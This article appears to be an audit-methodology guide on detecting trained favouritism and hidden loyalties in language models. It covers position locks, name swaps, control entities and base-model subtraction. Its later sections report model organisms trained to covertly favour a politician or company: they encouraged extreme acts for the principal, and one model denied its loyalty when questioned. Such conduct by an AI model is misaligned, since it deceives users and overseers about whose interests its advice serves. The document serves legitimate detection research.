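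Across the nine models, the index and the locked share correlate at -0.986. The researchers call this a structural consequence, not a finding, because the formula for the index almost guarantees it. In a locked dilemma, p1 and p2 lie on opposite sides of 50%, so their average is between 25% and 75%. Each locked dilemma therefore adds less than 0.5 to the sum behind the index, or nothing if the lock is complete, so more locked dilemmas mean a lower index whatever the model's values are.

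The dilemmas without a lock are more informative. Opus scored 0.62 on its seven unlocked dilemmas and Sonnet 0.87 on its nine, against 0.17 and 0.09 on their locked ones. Opus's overall score of 0.34 therefore mixes fairly firm choices with answers that mostly followed the letter. The higher scores can't replace the overall score, though, because a model may be free of the lock only on dilemmas where it leans strongly.

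### How many locks would an indifferent model show by chance?

A model that picks at random will sometimes favour the same letter under both labellings. The auditor needs to know how often this happens before treating a locked share as evidence.

With 20 draws per labelling, the chance of a 10-10 tie is the number of ways to choose 10 draws out of 20, divided by 2^20:

184,756 / 1,048,576 = 0.176

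The remaining 0.824 divides equally between a majority for A and a majority for B, at 0.412 each. The chance of the same majority under both labellings is:

0.412² + 0.412² = (1 - 0.176)² / 2 = 0.339

An indifferent model would therefore seem locked on about 6 of 18 dilemmas, with a standard deviation of 2. DeepSeek seemed locked on all 18, far more than expected from an indifferent model. Opus seemed locked on 11, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and an indifferent model would reach 11 or more only about 2% of the time. Sonnet seemed locked on 9, and an indifferent model would reach 9 or more about 12% of the time. The researchers therefore treat the lock as established for DeepSeek and Opus, and as undetermined for Sonnet.

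The number of locked dilemmas alone may understate the evidence that Sonnet had a letter habit. Using only that number tests whether Sonnet was indifferent on all 18 dilemmas, which is very unlikely given its index of 0.87 on nine of them. If Sonnet was indifferent only on the other nine, the chance that all of those would look locked is 0.339^9, or about 1 in 17,000. So Sonnet probably did have a letter habit, though 9 locked dilemmas out of 18 can't establish it without the other scores.

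Increasing the number of draws raises this chance floor because ties become rarer. The floor is 42% with 100 draws per labelling and approaches 50% with more. Counting letters works better than comparing majorities. Over 40 balanced draws, an indifferent model gives about 20 Bs, and so does a model that always picks the same value, because that value is labelled B in half the draws. A locked model gives close to 0 or 40. An indifferent model gives one letter at least 27 times in only about 4% of dilemmas.

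### The same models through different access paths

The researchers first collected Claude's answers through Claude Code, a command-line program for subscribers that adds its own instructions to the prompt. They then asked the dilemmas again through Anthropic's API, which lets programmers send prompts to a model directly, and once more through the API with reasoning enabled. Each cell below gives the extremity index, followed by the number of locked dilemmas out of 18.

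| Model | Claude Code | API | API with reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11) | 0.66 (7) | 0.64 (4) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9) | 0.79 (5) | 0.67 (3) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 (1) | 0.85 (2) | 0.76 (1) |

Opus's locked share fell from 0.61 to 0.39 and then to 0.22. DeepSeek changed even more, with an index of 0.06 through an agent program that left it little room to reason and 0.63 through its API with reasoning allowed. An auditor who used only the first access path would have reported that Opus was fairly neutral and DeepSeek almost completely neutral.

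Reasoning often weakens order effects. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* also reports that reasoning models performed more evenly across positions when they answered questions based on several documents. It is less clear how much reasoning contributed to Opus's results. The whole rise in its index came before the researchers enabled reasoning, and afterwards it reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts. Its counts of locked dilemmas, 7 and 4, are close to or below the 6 expected from an indifferent model, so the difference between them is weak evidence of a further change.

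The researchers claim only that a locked answer is invalid as a measure of values because it follows the option's letter, while an answer that follows the options' content is valid for the conditions in which the model gave it. They do not call the later readings the models' true values. Other settings also change the answers. Adding generic agent instructions to the API prompt changed Opus's choice rates by an average of 17 percentage points and Sonnet's by 13. Sonnet's index also fell when reasoning was enabled, so removing locks did not bring its scores steadily closer to one final value.

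Language is one of those conditions. When every model except DeepSeek was tested again in English, choice rates moved by an average of 15 to 26 points and the preferred option changed in two to six dilemmas, depending on the model. Opus's index rose from 0.66 to 0.82, while GPT-5.5's fell from 0.96 to 0.87. Opus chose less firmly than Haiku in both languages.

A later model, Claude Opus 5, also locked on three dilemmas in Korean with reasoning at maximum effort, while Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and the older Sonnet 4.6 each locked on four. A difference of one dilemma is too small to show that newer models lock less. In English, Opus 5 locked on at most one dilemma at any of five effort settings. Its index stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 while the share of prompts on which it reasoned rose from 0% to 22%. More effort therefore made little difference in English, where there was little locking to remove.

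### Does a lock mean that the model is indifferent?

Researchers disagree about when counterbalancing hides a bias. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences behind models' choices, argues that a model that always answers "A" when forced to choose is expressing indifference. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. On this reading, the 50% average for the $3,000 question correctly reflects the model's indifference, and counterbalancing has not hidden a bias.

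*Utility Engineering* also reports, as evidence, that averaging over both orders made its statistical model of preferences much better at predicting choices it was not fitted to. But that model has no term for position, so averaging should improve its predictions whether the letter habit expresses indifference or hides a preference. The car example is stronger evidence because the choice changes sensibly on either side of the lock. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report a compatible result for choices between investments. Presentation changed how strongly models preferred an option, but usually changed the ranking only when a model valued the options almost equally.

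DeepSeek doesn't fit this account easily. It locked on every dilemma when it answered without reasoning, but made fairly firm choices when it could reason. Reasoning may have created those preferences rather than revealed them, but calling the model indifferent would still have misdescribed how it behaves for the many people who use it with reasoning.

Offering a neutral answer is a more direct test. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that a main finding of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when the model could choose a neutral answer. Forced-choice results may therefore depend on the lack of a neutral answer, even when the auditor has balanced the order of the options.

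An auditor can also adapt the car example by changing the price of one option until the model stops giving the same letter in both orders. Suppose the invented model always answers "A" when the suppliers' prices are equal. It chooses Arden in both orders once Arden is 2% cheaper, but chooses Brook in both only once Brook is 6% cheaper. Half the difference between these thresholds, 2% of the price, measures a preference for Arden that the 50% average hid. Half their sum, 4%, measures the letter habit. Equal thresholds would suggest that the model has no preference between the suppliers. The calculation assumes that a discount has the same effect for either supplier, and it doesn't work if the model keeps answering "A" at any price.

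### What to report beside the average

A counterbalanced average should be reported with the rate in each order, preferably for every template, because averaging across templates can hide locks that run in opposite directions. The report should also give the locked share and the share expected by chance. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas that uses models as judges, also reports the pairs whose verdict changes with the order as a separate result. It counts the two orders of a pair as one case, since treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size.

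The auditor should record the model version and date, the program or API, any system prompt, the language, and the reasoning setting so that someone else can repeat the test. Opus often skipped reasoning when it was available, so the auditor should also record how often the model reasoned.

Forced choices can't reveal ties. *BayesJudge* (2026), which presents a statistical method for evaluating human and model judgements, proves that a split between two options, such as 60-40, is compatible with any share of ties below 100%. That share can be large. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. Its rankings exclude these answers. An auditor who also excludes neutral answers should report how many there were.

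Refusals also need an explicit scoring rule. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each unreadable answer as half a vote for each option. This keeps every prompt in the data but pulls the score towards 50%. If the invented model chooses Arden in 90% of its valid answers and refuses 40% of the prompts, its score becomes 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%. Dropping the refusals leaves the score at 90%, but that score covers only the prompts the model answered.

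Refusals can also depend on how the model is accessed. In the July 2026 study, Opus refused 74 of 720 prompts through the API and none through Claude Code. In a separate comparison through the API, adding agent instructions reduced its refusals from 85 to none.

The auditor should keep the full text of every answer, because a program that extracts letters can record refusals as choices. For one dilemma in that study, Haiku hedged or declined to choose in 26 of its 39 responses. The study's original program counted any A or B in the text as an answer, which made the dilemma look locked. When the researchers accepted only responses that began with one of the letters, 13 valid answers remained and the dilemma no longer looked locked.

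## What does changing the name in the prompt show?

A question's wording can push a model towards "yes" or towards praise, whoever the question is about, and showing the options in every order does not remove this effect. The auditor therefore uses an entity swap, repeating the prompt with a control entity in the principal's place. The wording affects both versions equally, so the auditor attributes the difference between the answers to the name.

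Suppose the auditor asks the invented fine-tuned model whether the company should renew its contract with Arden, then asks the same about Brook. The wording adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "yes" for either supplier, Arden's name adds 0.9, and Brook's name subtracts 0.4. A second, more encouraging wording adds 3.0 instead of 0.5.

| Invented question | Arden | Brook | Gap in log-odds | Gap in points |
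|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 1.4 (80%) | 0.1 (52%) | 1.3 | 28 |
| Encouraging wording | 3.9 (98%) | 2.6 (93%) | 1.3 | 5 |

Subtraction cancels the effect of the wording and leaves 1.3 both times, the sum of the 0.5 tilt and the 0.8 shift. In percentages, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 5 because the encouraging question gets a "yes" for almost any supplier. Questions that get a "yes" for control entities about half the time are therefore the most sensitive tests.

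### Keeping the rest of the prompt fixed

If a model writes the test material, changing the name in its prompt can also change the rest of the text. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of the name from the effect of the other changes. The experimenters generated feeds from evidence about real entities and from anonymised evidence. They then presented each feed once with real names and once with fictional ones, replacing the names one for one and changing nothing else. Comparing the two versions of one feed gives the effect of the names on the model that reads it, while comparing feeds from the two kinds of evidence, with real names in both, gives the effect of the differences in text. An auditor who asks a model to write a supplier profile for Arden and then another for Brook mixes these effects.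 Generating one profile and swapping the name afterwards avoids the problem.

Even a clean name swap needs a baseline, because models also change their answers after trivial edits. *Compared to What?* (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical case descriptions and counted how often the model's answer changed. When it kept the gender the same and paraphrased one sentence instead, the answer changed almost as often. Most of the apparent gender effect was therefore general sensitivity to the prompt.

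In a test of favouritism, the direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose that replacing Arden with Brook changes the model's answer on 14 of 100 templates. If all 14 changes favour Arden, the swap shows a consistent preference, but if seven favour each supplier, it shows no overall preference. Swapping one control entity for another gives the auditor a benchmark for both the number of changes and their balance.

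Some tests also fix the right answer. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) defines entity bias as the change in a prediction caused solely by substituting the name, in a text that already determines the correct label. Any change is then an error, which let the framework's developers automate the check across 16 models and about 1.9 billion data points. The renewal question leaves the answer open, so a model might reasonably draw on what it knows about a real supplier. But a weak preference is also more likely to affect the answer when the question is open.

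### One prompt for both names, or one prompt each

The auditor can ask the model to choose between Arden and Brook in a single prompt, as in the forced choice of the earlier sections, or name each supplier in a separate copy of the prompt, as in the renewal question.

Competition is sensitive to slight preferences, like any forced choice. The prompt needs counterbalancing, and the result gives only the difference between the two names. If each name comes with its own description, the auditor also has to exchange the descriptions. In *Position* (2026), a paper on how to test generative models for unfairness, a Mistral model had to work out which of two people, Philippe and Elena, was the manager. A detail about the two favoured Elena in one version and Philippe in the other, with 50 answers for each. At the less random of two sampling settings, the results were:

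| Version | Elena as manager | Philippe as manager | Ambiguous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail favours Elena | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Detail favours Philippe | 30% | 42% | 28% |

An auditor who ran only the first version would have found Elena ahead by 24 points. Most of that lead came from the detail. Averaged over both versions, Elena led by 40% to 34%, which is within sampling noise for so few answers. At the more random setting, Philippe led by 31% to 24%.

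Separate prompts avoid position bias between the names because each prompt contains only one. They also suit open-ended answers, where the auditor wants to know how harshly a model criticises a company or how readily it excuses a fault. Comparing these answers can reveal a double standard, where the model judges the same conduct differently depending on who did it. A prompt that names both companies could miss this, because the model may treat the two cases consistently when they appear side by side. However, open-ended answers to the same prompt can vary a good deal, so the auditor needs many runs for each name and a scoring rule that doesn't depend on the name.

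With several control entities, either design can show whether the principal scores unusually high or one control scores unusually low. Both designs will miss a loyalty that appears only in situations the template doesn't cover.

### Name preferences in models not tuned for loyalty

Ordinary models show large preferences when names are swapped. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six providers by having them choose between options labelled with different source names. For news, they wrote pairs of stories that matched in meaning but not in wording, attached a different outlet's name to each, and asked which story better met journalistic standards. For products, the name, price and description were identical and only the shopping platform differed. They controlled for order and calculated how often the models chose each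 source across all its pairings.

In the news test, GPT-4.1-Mini's win rates for outlets of different political leanings had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. When the model saw only the outlets' names and had to choose which had higher standards, the standard deviation was 29 points. That is about the maximum for this measure, and it means the model ranked the outlets almost without contradiction. With a standard deviation of 18 points, a principal that wins 15 points more often than the average control would be unremarkable.

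Some small models showed no spread in their win rates. For example, Llama-3.2-1B's standard deviation across shopping platforms was exactly zero. Khan and colleagues interpret low spreads as weak preferences, but a model that always chose the option in the same position would also produce zero, because each platform would win once and lose once per pairing.

They also tested the models on 3,855 real news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning article. They hid the source labels, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Swapping the labels noticeably changed which articles the models picked, and right-leaning articles were picked more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models to ignore their preconceptions about sources did little to reduce the preference and sometimes increased it.

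The study doesn't identify where these preferences come from. One possible explanation was how often an outlet's name appears near the phrase "journalistic standards" in collections of training text, but the counts did not match the rankings. Training after pretraining seems to matter. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek model share the same pretrained Llama model, but the standard deviation of their win rates for political news outlets was 19 points for the first and 4 for the second. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore change how strongly a model reacts to names, even if no one intends it to favour any of them.

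A name elsewhere in the prompt can matter more than the names the model compares. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of good and bad words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. The score is the average share of words paired in a way that favours the first name, so 0.5 means no preference. They varied one line in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation.

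| Identity given in the system prompt | GPT-4o's preference for GPT over Gemini |
|---|---|
| None | 0.527 |
| ChatGPT (true) | 0.943 |
| The rival model (false) | 0.002 |

Each figure comes from 240 runs. The reversal was sometimes incomplete. Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference for Gemini over GPT was 0.989 when the prompt gave its true identity and 0.556 when it gave a false one, which is not significantly different from an even split.

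Lehr and colleagues tested whether mentioning a model's name was enough to make a model prefer it. A system prompt that began "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for GPT, and it often strengthened the preference for the other model. They also told some models that they were Kingo, a made-up model, and those models then preferred Kingo and the made-up company that had supposedly trained it.

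The effect extended to real companies. GPT-4o's preference for OpenAI over Google was 0.979 when the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT and 0.100 when the prompt named the competitor. An auditor who tests a company's assistant through its public website may therefore find a preference for that company caused by a single line in the system prompt. The auditor should keep the system prompt fixed during a swap and repeat the test without any statement of identity. A preference that disappears without that statement is weak evidence of trained loyalty to the company.

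In another of their experiments, GPT-4o rated job candidates in separate prompts on a seven-point scale. Each candidate's profile praised one language model and dismissed another. When the prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, it gave the candidate who praised GPT an average of 5.17 and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When the prompt identified it as Gemini, the averages were 5.05 and 5.12. Because the ratings varied so little, a gap of 0.18 points amounts to about three quarters of a standard deviation, which makes it less trivial than it looks next to a score of 0.943. The 240 runs in each condition were enough to establish it.

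### Choosing the control entities

A good control entity resembles the principal in everything that could affect the answer except the suspected loyalty. It should belong to the same category, so a supplier is compared with another supplier and a head of government with another head of government. Within a category, fame can still make a large difference, as it did for the real skincare brand in Chu and Hou's study. Lehr and colleagues found a subtler case when they tested preferences for the heads of AI companies. When GPT-4o had the identity of ChatGPT, its preference for Sam Altman of OpenAI was 0.802 against Dario Amodei of Anthropic but only 0.380 against Sundar Pichai of Google. An auditor who used only Amodei as a control might have suspected a loyalty to Altman, while one who used only Pichai might have suspected the opposite.

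Lehr and colleagues suggest that fame explains the difference, because Altman and Pichai are more widely known than Amodei. Sentiment could also contribute, since the public writes more favourably about some well-known people than others. To choose control names that match on fame and sentiment, the auditor can prompt the base model for facts about each candidate person or company and for a description of them. The fine-tuned model is less suitable because the suspected training may have changed its descriptions.

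A control must also be plausible in the role the template gives it. In Khan and colleagues' tests, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. The electronics retailer BestBuy won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. Replacing BestBuy with a grocer in a question about laptops would produce a large gap, but it would show only that the model knows what the two companies sell. A control that suits one template may not suit another, so the auditor has to check the control in each template.

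The form of the name also matters. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. Names should therefore have a similar length and style, so an auditor should not compare a full company name with an abbreviation. Brook is a poor match for Arden in one respect, because only Arden begins with a vowel. Blumer and colleagues found a preference for first names that begin with a vowel, and it might extend to supplier names.

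It is better to use several control names, because no single control matches the principal on every property and because the principal can come first by chance. Suppose that without a loyalty, each name is equally likely to get the highest score. The principal will then come first half the time with one control, 20% of the time with four, and 5% of the time with 19. Coming first among 20 well-matched names is therefore reasonable evidence that the model treats the principal differently, while coming first among two is almost no evidence that the principal is exceptional. Repeating the test with the same two names would not help, because it would only measure the gap between them more precisely.

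Invented names seem to solve the matching problem, since a model can't have learned anything about a company that doesn't exist. They help measure how much a model responds to having any name in the slot, and using several gives a noise floor. Kingo was similarly useful because no earlier reputation could explain the models' preference for it.

But an invented name can itself change a model's answers. In a 2026 code review experiment, Qwen3.6-27B decided whether to merge a piece of code or test it first, and only a tag naming the model that had submitted the code varied. With English instructions, invented names raised the probability of merging by about 0.08 compared with no tag. With Polish instructions, they lowered it by about 0.02. Invented names also lack the fame of a real principal, so a gap between the two may reflect familiarity alone. And if the suspected training concerned a real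 company, the auditor can't expect the loyalty to appear when an invented name replaces that company's. It is usually best to use real controls matched to the principal, along with a few invented names.

### Name controls on a loyalty that was already known

Lamerton and Roger knew which politician their model organisms favoured, so their results show how name controls perform when the right answer is not in doubt. They created conversations that should bring out the loyal behaviour, which was encouraging extreme acts on the politician's behalf. In 200 of these the user supported the principal, and in another 100 the user supported one of eight other politicians. A second language model, the judge, decided whether the behaviour appeared. Their measure is:

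principal selectivity = 1 - share of conversations about other politicians in which the loyal behaviour appears

The table gives each model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

| Model | Loyal behaviour, principal | Loyal behaviour, other politicians | Principal selectivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 1% | 99% (94.6-99.8) |
| 7B | 69.5% | 0% | 100% (96.3-100) |
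| 32B | 70.0% | 0% | 100% (96.3-100) |
| 7B without negative examples | 77.0% | 19% | 81% (72.2-87.5) |

Selectivity means little without the first column of percentages, because a model that never showed the behaviour for anyone would have a selectivity of 100%. For the three main models, the contrast between about 70% and at most 1% is strong evidence of loyalty to one individual.

The fourth model was trained without negative examples, which show when not to produce the behaviour. Its 19 lapses were concentrated on politicians who resembled the principal. It showed the behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations about the most affected politician and in none of 11 about the least affected. Lamerton and Roger conclude that this model had learned loyalty to politicians like the principal, rather than to the principal alone. The samples for each politician are small, and the judge flagged too many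 conversations. Lamerton and Roger checked ten of its positive verdicts on conversations about other politicians and found three wrong, so the true number of lapses may be nearer 13 than 19.

An auditor's conclusion about this model would have depended on the choice of control. With the least affected politician as the control, the comparison would have been 77% to 0%, which looks like loyalty to one person. With the most affected, it would have been 77% to 53%. If a loyalty covered a whole category equally, a swap within that category would show no gap, and the auditor would clear a model with a strong trained bias. Controls should therefore include close matches, which test whether the loyalty is to an individual, and more distant ones, which can reveal a loyalty to a group. A gap that appears only with distant controls could also reflect other differences, such as fame and reputation.

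A name swap also can't show whether the behaviour helps the person named. According to the judge, the fourth model showed the trained behaviour in 39 of 100 conversations where the user held extreme views against the principal. The name seems to have triggered the behaviour even when the user opposed that politician. To check whom the behaviour helps, the auditor has to keep the name and reverse what the user wants.

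The swaps gave weaker results in audits than in these purpose-made conversations. Lamerton and Roger ran a static audit of the 7B model, using prompts written in advance, in what they call the ceiling condition, where the auditor knows both the principal and the circumstances in which the loyalty appears. They then repeated the audit with four other politicians in the principal's place. The audit detected a loyalty in 18% of 50 answers for the principal and in 4% to 8% for the alternatives. The 95% interval for the principal (9.8% to 30.8%) overlaps the intervals for the alternatives, whose upper limits range from 13.5% to 18.8%.

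Pooling the four controls makes the evidence stronger. Based on the percentages, they had between 10 and 14 detections in 200 answers, compared with 9 in 50 for the principal. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance in about 3% of such tests or fewer. The principal also stood out on three of four scores from an automated auditor that held whole conversations with the model.

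When the automated auditor knew the principal but not the circumstances, swapping the names revealed no meaningful difference between the politicians. In that condition, the model rarely showed the behaviour even for its own principal, so there was almost nothing to compare. The model was still loyal, so the lack of a difference was due to the prompts and not its training. A report that finds no difference between names should therefore include how often the behaviour appeared for any of them.

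A name swap run only on the fine-tuned model leaves out how often the untuned model produces the same output. In the same study's automated ceiling audits, people who read the transcripts found loyal-looking output in 8 of 20 audits (40%) of the trained 1.5B model and 14 of 20 audits (70%) of the 1.5B baseline, which had no loyalty training. An auditor therefore could not have treated the trained model's 40% as a sign of training. The result also doesn't show that training reduced the behaviour, because with so few audits the 95% intervals overlap (about 22% to 61% for the trained model and 48% to 85% for the baseline).

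Lamerton and Roger attribute the baseline's output to the extreme prompts. The automated auditor played an angry supporter of the politician, so a model that went along with the user would have seemed loyal to whomever the user supported. But on the fixed prompts, all three untuned models scored 0% after Lamerton and Roger checked the judge's verdicts by hand, even in the ceiling condition. How often a model with no trained loyalty looks loyal depends on the audit method, so the auditor has to measure that rate separately for each method.

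### One target, one control and no untuned run

In July 2026, a participant in a hackathon on secret loyalties audited a 7B model organism supplied by the organisers. When asked directly, the model denied any hidden loyalty. The participant then gave it business and legal scenarios that differed only in the name of the company, which was either a target or a control. The model recommended strict economic measures and regulatory scrutiny for the control, but for the target it excused market concentration, softened its compliance advice and suggested public relations strategies. The participant concluded that the model was biased towards the target.

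The design suits its purpose because separate prompts can reveal a double standard in advice that a forced choice would miss, and identical scenarios rule out the wording as an explanation. But the participant reported results for only one target and one control, reported none for an untuned model, and described the difference without saying how often it appeared.

The invented scores below rate how lenient a model's advice is, from 0 to 10. They show why changing the name in the fine-tuned model's prompt can't establish what fine-tuning did. In every row, the fine-tuned model is four points more lenient towards the target, and an audit of that model alone can show only this difference.

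| Invented history | Before fine-tuning: target, control | After fine-tuning: target, control |
|---|---|---|
| The model already favoured the target | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Fine-tuning made it more lenient towards the target | 4, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Fine-tuning made it harsher towards the control | 8, 8 | 8, 4 |

Only the second history looks like loyalty to the target. The first is a baseline tilt, which Khan and colleagues showed can be large in models that nobody tuned for loyalty. Such a tilt could arise here if the model had learned different things about the two companies, for example that one dominates its market and the other is a small competitor. The third history might come from training data that happened to criticise the control. A single pair of open-ended answers could also differ by chance.

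The organisers had deliberately trained this model to be loyal, so that loyalty could plausibly have contributed to the double standard. But the organisers disclosed that training, and an auditor of a commercial model would not have that information. The organisers also had not told participants who the principal was, and the participant's account doesn't explain why that target was chosen. Even a real preference for the target might therefore have been unrelated to the trained loyalty.

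Running the same scenarios on the model from before the loyalty training would distinguish the three histories. Adding more control companies would show whether the model treats the target unusually well or the one control unusually badly. Repeating each scenario would show how much of the difference is noise.

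## Which model should be subtracted, and what does the subtraction assume?

Base-model adjustment is the simplest way to find out how fine-tuning changed a model's preferences. The evaluator gives the base and fine-tuned models the same prompts and subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's.

The invented base model already had a tilt of 0.5 towards Arden and a position effect of 0.4. The first two columns give the log-odds of choosing Arden in each order, with the percentage in brackets.

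| Invented model | Arden first | Arden second | Average percentage | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 2.3 (91%) | 0.3 (57%) | 74% | 1.3 |
| Base model | 0.9 (71%) | 0.1 (52%) | 62% | 0.5 |
| Difference | | | 12 points | 0.8 |

The log-odds difference of 0.8 is exactly the shift that fine-tuning added. The average is 24 percentage points above 50%, but half of that gap was there before fine-tuning. Without the base model, the auditor might have attributed the whole gap to fine-tuning.

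The 12-point difference is a little too small, because fine-tuning also strengthened the position effect, which pulled the averaged percentage towards 50%. If the position effect had stayed at 0.4, the difference would have been 16 points. Converting the two averages to log-odds afterwards doesn't fix this, because it gives a difference of about 0.6 instead of 0.8.

### What fine-tuning must leave unchanged

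Base-model adjustment assumes that the preference is the only thing fine-tuning changed that affects the answer. Everything the two models share then contributes equally to both scores and cancels in the subtraction. This is a strong assumption, because fine-tuning on purchasing advice could also change how often the model refuses or teach it what each supplier sells, and either change would affect the difference between the scores.

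The prompts must also be identical, including the system prompt, because a trained preference may show up much less without it. One example comes from subliminal learning, in which one model passes a preference to another through training data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love wolves, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same Qwen chat model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student in one configuration named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in its training and 12.9% under an empty one. The reported baseline without fine-tuning was 8.9%, so an auditor who left out the system prompt would have found little gain.

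The system prompt also affects how often students name the wolf when they have picked up no preference for wolves. Students trained with an empty system prompt named the wolf 2.3% of the time when the system prompt used in testing identified them as Qwen, and 18.8% when it identified them as ChatGPT. The auditor should therefore measure the base model separately under each system prompt.

### Percentage points or log-odds?

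A rise from 95% to 98% is 3 percentage points, or 0.95 in log-odds. The same log-odds change would take a model from 50% to 72%.

Percentage points are useful for measuring consequences. If a purchasing model makes 1,000 choices a year, the first change gives Arden 30 more contracts and the second gives it 220. To measure what training did to the model, log-odds are more suitable, particularly when the auditor compares prompts with different starting rates. If the base model already chooses Arden 95% of the time, training can raise that rate by at most 5 points, however much favouritism it adds. The 3-point rise could still be a serious warning, because the same shift in log-odds might change many more choices on templates where Arden has a worse offer.

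*Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how the wording of training text affects models' reasoning about animal welfare, ran into this ceiling. Before any fine-tuning, both of its models preferred the answer that favoured animal welfare on 48 of 50 items. The researchers therefore relied on a preference score and treated this share as a secondary measure. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly preserved or eroded a stance the models already had.

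Log-odds are harder to estimate than percentages when a model almost always gives the same answer. A model with a true rate of 95% for "Arden" will answer "Arden" 20 times out of 20 in 36% of runs, and a model with a true rate of 98% will do so in 67%. After 20 such answers out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 83% to 100%, or from 1.6 to infinity in log-odds. If the base model and the fine-tuned model both answer "Arden" all 20 times, the auditor can't tell whether the log-odds shift between them is zero or very large.

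Token probabilities solve this problem. Before a model produces its next token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every token it could produce. If the two names start with different tokens and the model answers immediately, the auditor can calculate the log-odds from one prompt:

log-odds = ln P(first token of "Arden") - ln P(first token of "Brook")

This doesn't work as simply for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it happened to write.

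Probabilities can also show changes too small to alter the sampled answers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from teacher models that had been told to hate owls. The students named the owl as their favourite animal in 0% of sampled answers, yet they gave the owl a higher log-probability than the base model did.

### How an old tilt can look like a new loyalty

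The most important false positive occurs when fine-tuning weakens a position habit. In this invented example, the base model has a tilt of 1 towards Arden and a position effect of 6, so it chooses almost entirely by position. Fine-tuning lowers the position effect to 0.5 and leaves the tilt unchanged.

| Invented model | Arden first | Arden second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning: tilt 1, position 6 | 99.9% | 0.7% | 50% |
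| After fine-tuning: tilt 1, position 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 72% |

The counterbalanced score rises by 22 points, although fine-tuning added no preference for Arden. The base model already preferred Arden, but its position habit determined nearly every answer. Once the habit weakened, the existing preference could affect the choice. An auditor who saw only the averages would wrongly report a new preference.

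Averaging log-odds correctly gives a shift of 0, since (7 - 5) / 2 and (1.5 + 0.5) / 2 both equal 1. But the method needs token probabilities. With 100 sampled answers in each order, the base model could easily choose Arden 100 times when that name came first and never when it came second. After the usual correction of half an answer per side, those counts become log-odds of 5.3 and -5.3, which average 0. The auditor would estimate a shift of about 1 instead of 0.

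Fine-tuning can also mask real favouritism by strengthening a position effect. If a hypothetical base model has no favouritism and no position effect, and fine-tuning adds a favouritism shift of 1 and a position effect of 6, the base and fine-tuned models both average 50%.

Auditors can see both problems in the rates for each order. In the first example, the order part falls from 50 points to 10, so the assumption behind the subtraction fails. Auditors should expect such changes in practice, because in Kirin's study the bonus for the first reply rose and then disappeared as the same training continued.

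A different reference model could also have prevented the mistake. If any fine-tuning on purchasing data would have weakened the position habit, a model trained on similar data without favouritism would also score 72%. Subtracting that model's score would give a difference of zero, even in percentages.

### Three models an auditor could subtract

| Reference model | What the subtraction removes | What remains in the difference | Main cost |
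|---|---|---|---|
| Model with pretraining only | Preferences from pretraining | Effects of instruction tuning and of the suspected fine-tuning | It may not follow the instructions in the test |
| Starting checkpoint (the base model) | All preferences from before the suspected fine-tuning | Everything the fine-tuning changed, intended or not | The auditor needs access to the exact checkpoint |
| Matched control | Earlier preferences and the general effects of fine-tuning | The trained preference and chance differences between training runs | Someone has to train it, and needs to know the recipe |

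A base model, which has only been pretrained, is usually a poor choice to subtract when testing a chat model. It may continue the prompt instead of answering it, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models' survey answers were nearly evenly split once the order of the answer options was balanced. Subtracting an even split leaves almost all of the fine-tuned model's preference in place. Subtracting a base model makes sense when it is the checkpoint from which the suspected fine-tuning began.

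The starting checkpoint is the natural first reference because it requires no extra training. It also shows how much of the suspicious behaviour comes from the test. Lamerton and Roger's untuned models, for example, produced loyal-looking answers. But the starting checkpoint hasn't been through the fine-tuning, so it can't show how that kind of training changes a model when no loyalty is added.

A matched control supplies this information, but its developer must choose what replaces the suspected examples. *A balloon effect* (2026), a study of hidden traits, used two kinds of control. The models with the trait were trained on 200 questions and answers about a favourite animal, mixed with 400 ordinary answers from the base model. One control replaced the 200 animal examples with more ordinary answers. The other kept the animal sentences but put a random common animal in each.

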